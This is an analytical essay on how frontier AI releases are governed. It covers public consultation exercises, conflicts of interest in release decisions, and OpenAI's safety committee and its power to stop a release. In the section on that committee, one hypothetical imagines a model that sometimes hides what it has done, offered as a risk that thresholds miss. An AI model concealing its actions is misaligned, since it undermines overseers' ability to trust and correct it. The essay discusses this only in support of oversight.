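AI companies rarely consulted the public in 2022, according to *Going public* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Between spring 2022 and the following winter, the institute interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three experts on public participation. The practitioners thought that participation could make AI fairer and more useful to society, and could also improve products and the company's reputation. Between them the interviewees named 19 methods, ranging from surveys to citizens' juries and cooperatives, but they had no common vocabulary or standards.

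The companies most often held a quick consultation, usually late in development. Sometimes they consulted specialists in law, education or health but no members of the public. One practitioner said that outside experts signed confidentiality agreements and that the company owned whatever they worked on together. Another said that the public had no meaningful role at their company, and that even their own team produced little more than research and "vague recommendations".

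The interviews also help explain why so little happened. Participation takes time and money, and product teams had tight deadlines. The staff who cared about it often worked apart from the people building the models, and it was unclear who was responsible for it. Companies had little reason to publish what they tried, because they could expect criticism for doing it badly, so they didn't learn from each other's attempts. Some practitioners were so worried about exploiting the communities they consulted that they wondered whether it would be better not to consult at all.

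Twelve interviews are too few to represent an industry, and several interviewees were reluctant to discuss specific projects. In 2024, Cohen and Suzor still described real opportunities to participate as scarce, but they relied partly on an earlier publication of the same interviews. The larger exercises that companies have run since are better evidence of change.

In May 2023, OpenAI announced a grant programme to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten received $100,000 each. OpenAI expected each team to involve at least 500 participants. The teams tried video discussions, chatbots that drew out people's values, and methods for finding statements that opposing groups could both support. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines on subjects including vaccine information,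 and more than 72% of Democrats, of Independents and of Republicans supported them.

The teams also ran into the same problems as in the example of the 112 people. In every Collective Dialogues session, a small group felt strongly that AI assistants should not refuse certain questions, and majority voting overrode them. The Inclusive.AI team compared voting methods and found that people considered a method fairer if it gave everyone an equal say and also showed how strongly each person felt. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. OpenAI had said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. In response to them, it created a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

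Anthropic ran its own exercise in 2023, called Collective Constitutional AI. A "constitution" here is a list of principles that the company uses to train its model, Claude. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for large group discussions. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own constitution, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3, so the public had some influence on a commercial product, though Anthropic decided how much.

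OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with company policy more directly. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts to an AI model. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behavior. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

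The 80% figure is easy to overinterpret. The participants did not read the rulebook, so they didn't endorse 80% of it. The figure also depends on the prompts OpenAI chose and on how one particular model interpreted the rules. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Researchers did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

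Microsoft AI, which trains Microsoft's own models, chose a more traditional public consultation. It published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" in September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the company had already consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public. Microsoft asked, among other things, whether "human flourishing" was concrete enough to evaluate and how the rules should apply when several AI agents work together. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that Microsoft planned to publish what it learned, followed by a revised code before the end of the year. Comparing the revised code with the draft will provide the first real evidence of whether the comments mattered.

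These exercises all asked the public what a model should do or refuse to do once people are using it, and none asked whether, when or to whom a company should release it. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which announced its grants, says that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But the company limited the grants to model behaviour because it could test participants' recommendations by comparing different versions of a model.

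It made sense to experiment with public input on a model's behaviour, because a company can adjust behaviour repeatedly and at little cost, whereas a release decision involves trade secrets, a launch date and a lot of money. But this leaves the more important question, whether to release the model, to the company. A developer could adopt every rule the public proposed and still release a model that most of the public would have preferred it to withhold. If it publishes the weights, other people can remove the behaviour the public asked for.

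A 2023 exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, came a little closer. CIP asked people about the risks of AI and passed recommendations to OpenAI, including monitoring a model's effects carefully after deployment and sharing data on how people use it. Citizens Foundation (2023) records that OpenAI had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and that six participants discussed the results with the company at a roundtable. OpenAI said it would consider the findings in its work on public input into deployment. The exercise still didn't give participants a vote, or even a formal comment, on a particular release. OpenAI's 2019 talks with researchers and activists about GPT-2 were more relevant to an actual release, but OpenAI picked the participants and they weren't a cross-section of the public.

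### How to recognise a real consultation

A consultation has to begin while the decision is still open. One practitioner told the Ada Lovelace Institute about companies that ship a product, discover that it hurts a particular community and then rush to that community for help fixing it. Microsoft did better by seeking comments on its draft AI code of conduct before the code was due to start guiding development in 2027. Its current models had not been trained on the code, so the comments could still affect the models it governs. However, The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the company had already worked on the draft for five or six months, so some of the basic choices were probably difficult to reopen.

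For a release decision, asking stakeholders early means asking before the company's own staff start using the model widely. The developer could first ask about hypothetical models, as Saunders suggests, then ask a narrower question about test results and safeguards once it has a real model.

Participants also need enough information to disagree. For a release, that would include the expected benefits, the test results and how uncertain they are, and realistic alternatives, such as giving the model only to hospitals for three months. Some details would help attackers, so a smaller group might have to see them in confidence while everyone else gets a summary. Cohen and Suzor also want the public to have information from sources other than the company. Otherwise people can only argue with the developer using evidence it selected.

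OpenAI's 2025 exercise was weak in this respect. Participants judged individual replies and did not have to weigh one principle against another. The company acknowledged that participants might not have considered effects that appear only at scale, such as political persuasion aimed at millions of people. Many release decisions depend on this type of effect.

Someone has to pay for participants' time. The campaign groups behind the standards letter want standards bodies to help offset differences in resources without compromising participants' independence. This is difficult for a developer, because people may hesitate to criticise a company that pays them and might invite them back. That pressure would be weaker if several companies contributed to a fund and an outside body chose the participants. Fixed payments that don't depend on what participants say would also help.

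Finally, participants should get a written answer. The same groups would require a standards body to show how it dealt with input at every stage, including which suggestions it rejected and why. OpenAI partly met this test in 2025 by publishing its data and discussing changes it did not adopt. For a release, the answer would have to come before the launch so that people had a chance to object.

A company determined to ignore stakeholders could still do all this. I would add a simpler check by asking the developer at the start what it could hear that would change its mind. If it can't think of anything, it should announce its decision instead of asking for input.

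### Expertise, pressure groups and absent people

Developers may doubt that ordinary people understand frontier AI well enough to help, and on technical matters they have a point. A majority vote cannot establish whether a model can break into a well-defended network, and the standards letter similarly treats climate science and human rights law as not subject to stakeholder preferences. But, as in Lazar's example of contact-tracing apps, technical knowledge can't determine how much risk is worth accepting.

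People can't judge how much risk to accept without understanding something about the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees thought participation was easier for a specific product, such as a medical device, than for a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list. Experience in other fields also suggests that people deliberate better when the problem is clearly defined and they have plenty of background information. A jury could probably say something useful about whether hospitals should get a model three months before everyone else, but I doubt it could say much about whether the model is "safe".

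Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that people became more confident that the public could help guide AI after taking part in a discussion. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the quality of their advice. People's opinions also changed often, which is a reason to give them time to think and to be wary of one-off polls.

In an open consultation, a trade association or campaign can submit hundreds of similar comments, and a developer that counts them will mistake the group's effort for broad public support. The developer should read comments for their evidence and arguments, and count opinions only in a properly drawn sample. Choosing participants by lot makes it much harder for a group to fill a meeting with its supporters.

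Excluding organised groups would be a mistake, though. Cohen and Suzor argue that people need to organise to pool money and knowledge and to challenge powerful institutions. A consumer group might know that thousands of people have experienced the same AI-assisted fraud, which an isolated victim is unlikely to know. The more serious inequality is that developers can always afford to organise, unlike many of the people they affect.

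People in other countries are harder to include than the companies' language about humanity suggests. Anthropic's participants were all in the United States. OpenAI's 2025 participants all had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Most of OpenAI's grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with limited access to digital technology, and some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team in the Philippines struggled because speech recognition software performed poorly in Tagalog and other local languages. A sample that leaves out the people with the least access to AI will probably underestimate how many people would bear its risks without its benefits.

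Larger international exercises are possible. In 2022 Meta and Stanford University brought together several thousand people from more than 30 countries to discuss bullying and harassment on Meta's services. A global discussion still doesn't settle whose rules should apply. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a constitution drafted by a private company lacks legitimacy because it doesn't come from a self-governing political community. He proposes that the citizens of each jurisdiction help draft a constitution that developers would have to use in training every frontier model operating there. This would give citizens much more power than any company has offered them. But it would do little for people in one country if a model released under another country's rules helps someone attack them.

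Future people can't take part in a consultation. A panel could appoint someone to argue on their behalf, and probably should for irreversible releases, such as the publication of weights. But that person would be guessing what future people want, and could claim their support for almost anything. Equal consideration of interests works better here than votes, because assessors can at least estimate the harm to people who will be alive in 50 years without claiming to know their views.

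I worry most about the objection that a consultation can make a decision look legitimate when the company has already made it. Critics call this "participation washing". One expert interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute recalled meetings where the people in charge treated the expert's presence as approval. A company that can say it listened to 1,000 people may face less pressure from regulators and journalists than one that listened to nobody, even if both release the same model on the same day.

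Consultation can still help when it is only advisory. It can uncover a harm that the developer missed, and a published record makes it harder for the developer to claim later that nobody warned it. But the company should describe the exercise as advice and publish the dissent along with the agreement. Cohen and Suzor would go further and let people challenge decisions outside the company's own channels, with power divided so that the company doesn't judge the challenge. Under that arrangement, the 12 people at risk of fraud could still challenge the decision if they lost the vote.

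## How financial and other interests affect judgement

The other standard for release decisions is that the people making them should not stand to gain from the outcome. An executive who owns shares in a developer might act out of deliberate self-interest, releasing a new model for the money despite knowing it isn't safe. Or the executive might sincerely conclude that the model is safe, after accepting the reassuring test results at once and sending the worrying ones back for another check. Honesty doesn't prevent this second kind of bias, because people don't notice it in themselves.

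Penalties can deter an executive who knows a model is dangerous, but they do much less to deter one who believes it is safe and so doesn't expect to be penalized.

### Sincere bias

Auditors are a well-studied example because the companies whose accounts they check also pay them. Cain recounts in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing and sold both services to the same clients. When the energy company Enron overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose the errors. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) attribute such failures to "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realize how compromised they have become.

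Experiments suggest that people believe their own biased judgements. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed people's judgements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. If people had merely been saying what suited their side, that incentive should have made them more neutral.

Judgement can be biased without a financial interest. Saunders's doubt about people who have spent years building a system applies even to those who own no shares. A manager may not want to let the team down, and a researcher may need a successful launch to get promoted. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of a medical panel, describes researchers who stake their careers on a theory and then resist the conclusion that it had no merit. The critique takes one side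 in a long dispute about Lyme disease, but its point applies to researchers on both sides.

Ideology is harder to deal with. *Food for thought?* (Newton, Lloyd-Williams and colleagues, 2016), a study of British advisers on food policy, counts it as a possible source of conflict but acknowledges that it is often difficult to distinguish from ordinary disagreement about policy. A panel that excluded both people who expect AI to cure cancer and people who expect it to kill everyone would consist largely of people who had never thought much about the subject. Non-financial interests can also favour caution, since a researcher who is famous for warning about AI may lose some standing if nothing goes wrong.

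There is little evidence on how much non-financial interests affect judgement. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of medical advice, only one of which dealt with a non-financial interest. In that study, guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely as others to recommend routine breast cancer screening. But it covered only 12 guidelines, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so there may be no effect. Any difference may also arise because radiologists know more about screening.

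### When the developer gains and society loses

Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion and bring its users another $1 billion in benefits. It would also have a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in harm to third parties, and the developer would have to pay for a tenth of that harm.

The expected harm is 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion, and the developer's share of it is $0.5 billion. The developer's expected net gain is therefore $2 billion − $0.5 billion = $1.5 billion. Society's expected net loss is $2 billion, because $2 billion + $1 billion − $5 billion = −$2 billion. Third parties bear the other $4.5 billion of expected harm without compensation.

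A purely self-interested developer would release the model as long as the chance of disaster was below 20%, when its share of the expected harm reaches $2 billion. The release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 3%. Between those figures, the developer profits from a release that leaves society worse off.

A developer that cared only about society could make the same mistake. If enthusiasm for the model led it to put the chance of disaster at 2% instead of 5%, it would expect society to gain $1 billion and would release the model in good faith. Nobody can currently estimate such risks well enough to detect an error of three percentage points.

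Making the developer pay for all of the harm would correct its motive, because it would then expect to lose $3 billion. But a developer that underestimated the risk, putting the chance at 1%, would still expect to gain $1 billion and go ahead. The developer might also be unable to pay. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Anthropic's warning that even the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

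Private interests can also make a developer too cautious. Suppose a model for diagnosing rare diseases would earn its developer $0.2 billion and bring patients benefits worth $2 billion. There is a 1% chance that it causes $20 billion in harm, of which the developer would again pay a tenth. If that happened, the developer would also lose $30 billion of business to its rivals because of the scandal.

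| Expected value, in billions of dollars | Risky general release | Rare-disease model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Benefit to users or patients | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Harm to third parties | −5.0 | −0.2 |
| Part of that harm the developer pays for | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Developer's business lost to rivals | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Result for the developer** | **+1.5** | **−0.12** |
| **Result for society** | **−2.0** | **+2.0** |

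The developer would keep the rare-disease model to itself, although society would gain $2 billion from its release. Losing customers to a rival is very bad for the developer, but for society it is mostly a transfer from one company to another. Someone with no stake in the company would be more willing to release the rare-disease model and less willing to release the risky one.

### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

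The best real-world evidence comes from the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs. Members declare their financial ties, and those with ties vote on the same questions as those without, so researchers can compare how the two groups vote.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined transcripts of 221 FDA drug advisory committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict, but committee members withdrew in only about 1% of cases. The analysis of votes covered 76 meetings, 34 of which were unanimous. Where the vote was split, people with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the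 drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have changed the outcome at any of them.

The association came from ties to competitors. Members with ties to the drug's own manufacturer were, if anything, less likely to support it, although only 11 meetings allowed this comparison and the result is very uncertain. If members were simply voting for their own financial gain, one would expect the opposite. The FDA may have screened out the people with the strongest ties to the manufacturer. Or people who work with drug companies may generally think better of drugs, which would be a sincere bias.

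According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the FDA's supporters thought the study by Lurie and colleagues proved that the agency's policies were working, while Lurie replied that nobody would accept this much bias in a jury. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the agency over disclosure. Conflicts can also have a large effect at a particular meeting even if their average effect is small. In 2005, after the period the study covered, a committee considered three painkillers suspected of causing heart problems. Members who had received consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

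Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She also separated different kinds of ties:

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | Share voting for the sponsor if members with no ties split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
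| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Advisory board member for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The sponsor is the company seeking approval, and I converted the odds into the percentages in the last column. The pattern makes sense, since someone who works for several competing companies has less reason to favour any one of them. An adviser to a single AI developer may therefore be a bigger worry than an adviser to all of them, at least when the question is whether to release that developer's model. On a question that affects the whole industry, such as whether to regulate it, the adviser to all of them might be just as conflicted.

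None of this proves that the money changed anyone's vote. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, and the experts they hire may be unusually good. Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes a study by James Cooper and Joseph Golec, who compared committees' decisions with objective criteria and concluded that the fear of pro-industry bias may be misplaced. Excluding experts can also leave a committee without expertise it needs. One committee discussed the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict.

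Across all the medical advice that Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed, documents with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to make favourable recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). They warn that 15 of the 21 studies may have compared documents that also differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. I think all this evidence most likely reflects a modest bias towards the sponsor, which is much larger where the tie is close and exclusive.

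People meant to represent the public can also have conflicts of interest. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 FDA committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes, but it suggests a risk for AI release panels, where a developer that funds consumer groups could have a sympathetic panel member representing the public.

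### How disclosure can make advice worse

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in an experiment with 147 students and jars of coins. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it contained between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In half of the groups with this conflict, a note in large type under the advice disclosed the adviser's incentive.

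| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

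Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate about twice as much. The estimators trusted the advice less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The estimators' earnings fell, though the drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain suggests two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may deliberately inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which makes it easier to think of themselves as honest.

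In the coin experiment, the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, at close to the jars' average value of $18.16. Participants tended to guess too low, and the inflated advice happened to push their guesses up. But individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error was still larger with disclosure. A second experiment, which had 261 participants and used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem by giving everyone better information. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they earned more for accuracy, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Later work has confirmed this extra exaggeration more clearly than the harm to the people receiving the advice.

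Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers would benefit if people chose the worse one. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of people followed the advice if the adviser's interest was not disclosed, compared with 81% if it was. After a disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable turning it down, partly because refusing might imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to follow it if they could decide in private or had time to think.

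Disclosure works better if people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept a payment scheme that rewarded misleading advice. When they could keep it secret, 63% accepted it, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the proportion of people who ended up with an accurate answer rose from 14% to 35%. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that professional norms also matter, because disclosure can reduce bias where people believe clients come first and increase it where they believe self-interest does.

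Disclosure has had mixed results outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research showing that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, while a federal law had little effect on the average payment to doctors and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the more encouraging experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

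### The interests at stake in frontier AI

We can't tell from these studies how biased AI executives are. Nobody has compared release decisions by people with and without a financial stake, which would be hard because there are few major releases and almost everyone who decides on them has a stake. The experiments involved small sums and mostly strangers, with no lawyers or long-standing colleagues. They are better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how strong it would be inside a company.

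The drug committees are closer to real release decisions, but their members have much less at stake. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. Each member also had only one vote among a dozen or so, and the agency could ignore the committee's advice. An executive at a frontier developer may have a far larger investment and the final say. This is a reason to expect more bias, although the executive also knows the product better and will get more of the blame if it causes a disaster.

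Staff equity is the most obvious interest. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced in *Anthropic confidentially submits draft S-1 to the SEC* that it had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. It published the full filing in October, and CBS News reported that the company's value was expected to exceed $1 trillion. Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic files for IPO* that a listing could let some employees sell shares they have earned. If an employee has $5 million in shares and believes that postponing a release would reduce their price by 4%, a delay just before the sale would cost that employee $200,000, while a delay a year later might cost nothing. This interest can make the employee more inclined to see a worrying test result as a false alarm, even without thinking about the money.

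Developers have also committed to buying large amounts of computing power. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts Anthropic's commitments at more than $180 billion, based on the company's own announcements. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be more than $1.5 billion a month. A developer with commitments this large needs revenue even if its next model isn't ready. Amazon and Google have two financial interests in Anthropic, since PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) describes them as both its largest investors and its largest commercial partners.

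Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI and SpaceX have also moved towards raising money from the public, and in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios expected investors to compare Anthropic's finances with OpenAI's. A developer that delays a model may look weaker to investors just when it needs their money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, but Axios says this could lead some investors to value its shares less. Who controls the votes and the board also affects how much the public purpose restrains the company.

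Developers may also profit from safety rules that burden their rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, from November 2026, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese models with published weights while those models were undercutting them on price. A Mozilla report had estimated in September that such models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, described the timing of calls to slow down as "very suspicious", but she thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also believes many of these views are sincere, but he worries that the companies could form a "safety cartel".

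A company can profit from a warning that is true. Nobody can recall published weights, regardless of who published them or who benefits from saying so. A more useful test is whether a company supports rules that would restrict its own releases. Blocking Chinese models costs an American developer very little and removes a cheap competitor, whereas an independent body with the power to stop any release could cost it billions. This test is imperfect, because a general slowdown might help the leading company keep its lead.

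Developers can reply that their reputation and their employees' convictions also push them towards caution. Hospitals and banks won't buy from a company they don't trust, and many people went to work at these companies because they were worried about AI. Some are willing to resign over those worries, as Saunders did. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably expensive for OpenAI, and a company that cared only about next quarter's revenue might not have done it.

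I find this reply partly convincing, but reputation is a good safeguard only when the public can trace the harm to a particular company, which may be impossible if criminals use several models. People's convictions can also favour either release or delay. An employee who believes that their company is the most responsible one has a sincere reason to want it to stay ahead, and therefore to release quickly. Acting on that belief can also make the employee richer, which is a good reason to have someone else check the belief.

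### Which remedies address which problem

Newton and colleagues sort the ways of handling conflicts of interest into "deny", "describe" and "diminish". Their example of describing is a British government committee on nutrition, which published its members' interests every year. Of its 17 members, 11 declared advisory roles or research funding from industry. The researchers found little sign that the committee did anything about these conflicts beyond publishing them.

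| Remedy | Effect on deliberate self-interest | Effect on sincere bias | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Can deter people if they can avoid the conflict or others can punish them | Little, and it may make the bias worse | The interest itself |
| Recusal (withdrawing from the decision) | Takes away the person's vote | Keeps the person's judgement out of the vote | Colleagues with the same interest |
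| Divestment (selling the shares) | Removes the gain from a higher share price | Removes one source of bias | Career, loyalty and beliefs |
| Pay unrelated to the decision | Removes the reward for a launch | Weakens the financial source | Shares the person already owns, and hopes of promotion |
| Separate funding | Lets reviewers say no without losing their budget | Makes reviewers less dependent on the developer | Reviewers' own beliefs and friendships |

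Disclosure is particularly weak protection for third parties. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing, and investors who read this can decide not to buy the shares, but someone whose hospital is hit by a cyberattack has no similar way to avoid the risk.

Recusal works on a committee of 13 where three people have conflicts. At a developer where every senior decision-maker owns shares, it would leave nobody to decide, so the company would need outsiders to decide instead. Divestment is more practical for a small group, such as the people who judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company could pay them in cash and give them the same bonus whether they recommend release or delay. But it would probably have to pay them more, and without shares they would have one less financial reason to worry about a disaster that might ruin the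 company.

These changes to individuals' pay would not alter the company's incentives. In the example of the risky release, the developer would still expect to gain $1.5 billion, and a safety adviser on a fixed salary would still work for people who wanted that money. Changing this requires increasing the company's liability or giving someone outside it a say in the decision.

When staff sincerely misjudge a model's risk, the developer needs a second estimate from someone who didn't build the model and doesn't depend on the developer for income. How the company presents that estimate also matters. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people discounted biased advice properly only when they received unbiased advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the biased advice was clearly slanted. If staff put the risk at 2% and the outsider puts it at 5%,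 the developer's board should therefore see both estimates together before it decides, with a note of who stands to gain from each.

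## Who inside a company can stop a release

A board that sees two estimates of a model's risk can act on the higher one only if it can hold the model back. Many people inside a frontier developer can advise against a release, but far fewer have stop authority, the power to prevent or halt one. OpenAI has given some of that authority to a committee of directors from the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic leaves stop authority with management but lets an outside trust elect most of the board that management answers to.

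### OpenAI's path from advice to approval

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group first judges which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group then advises OpenAI's leadership, which in the framework means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Leadership decides whether to release the model and can accept a risk that the advisers would not. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

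The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI reorganised six months later. It had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed that a new company run the business while the nonprofit concentrated on charity. According to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), written by critics of the plan, the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities. They let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI agreed to 20 conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

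| Who | Part in a release decision | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards, then advises leadership | None |
| Chief executive or designated person | Decides | Full |
| Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Reviews and approves safety and security actions | Can require safeguards or halt the release |
| The nonprofit's full board | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Indirect |
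| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Check that the nonprofit's directors do their duty | Indirect, through the courts |

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The conditions appear in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, which lets the board decide how to weigh profit against the public good.

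The duty rules out a motive for releasing quickly, but a director can still support a quick release by arguing that revenue pays for safety research, or that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead. Both arguments concern the mission and either might be correct, but they are also the ones a sincerely biased director would find most convincing.

Whether directors stop a release therefore depends a lot on how they understand the mission. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reports that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped "safely" from the mission statement. However, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of the technology. A director who thinks mainly about benefits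 might object to a month's delay because it postpones them, while one who follows Delaware's description would first have to ask whether the model was safe.

The memorandum also gives the Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, under a contract between the nonprofit and the company. For actions this right covers, the company must get the committee's consent, not just consult it. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the company needs approval to begin a dangerous internal test or only to launch a product.

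The committee's strongest power is to halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. This power lets the committee act on dangers that nobody thought of when writing the thresholds. For example, a new model might score below every threshold for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but testers might notice that it sometimes hides what it has done. The committee can stop that release, which a policy based only on thresholds would allow.

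Several conditions are meant to keep the committee independent. Its chair must not sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as the company's directors. Within a year, the nonprofit also had to have at least one other director who was not on the company's board.

People outside the company gain a representative of sorts in Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by that state's voters. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A person harmed by a release can't enforce the memorandum, because it applies only to the parties that signed it, but could complain to the attorney general, who has the power to act.

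OpenAI had already promised in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, to work diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could stand in the way of broad benefit. That is a lower standard than requiring that nobody have anything to gain, but it is realistic for a company that pays its staff partly in shares. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain warns, however, that another Charter promise would need to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding. That promise was to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

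### The committee's record

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

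His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real, but it leaves out which models were delayed, why and for how long. The two delays could have lasted days or months. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything management strongly opposed.

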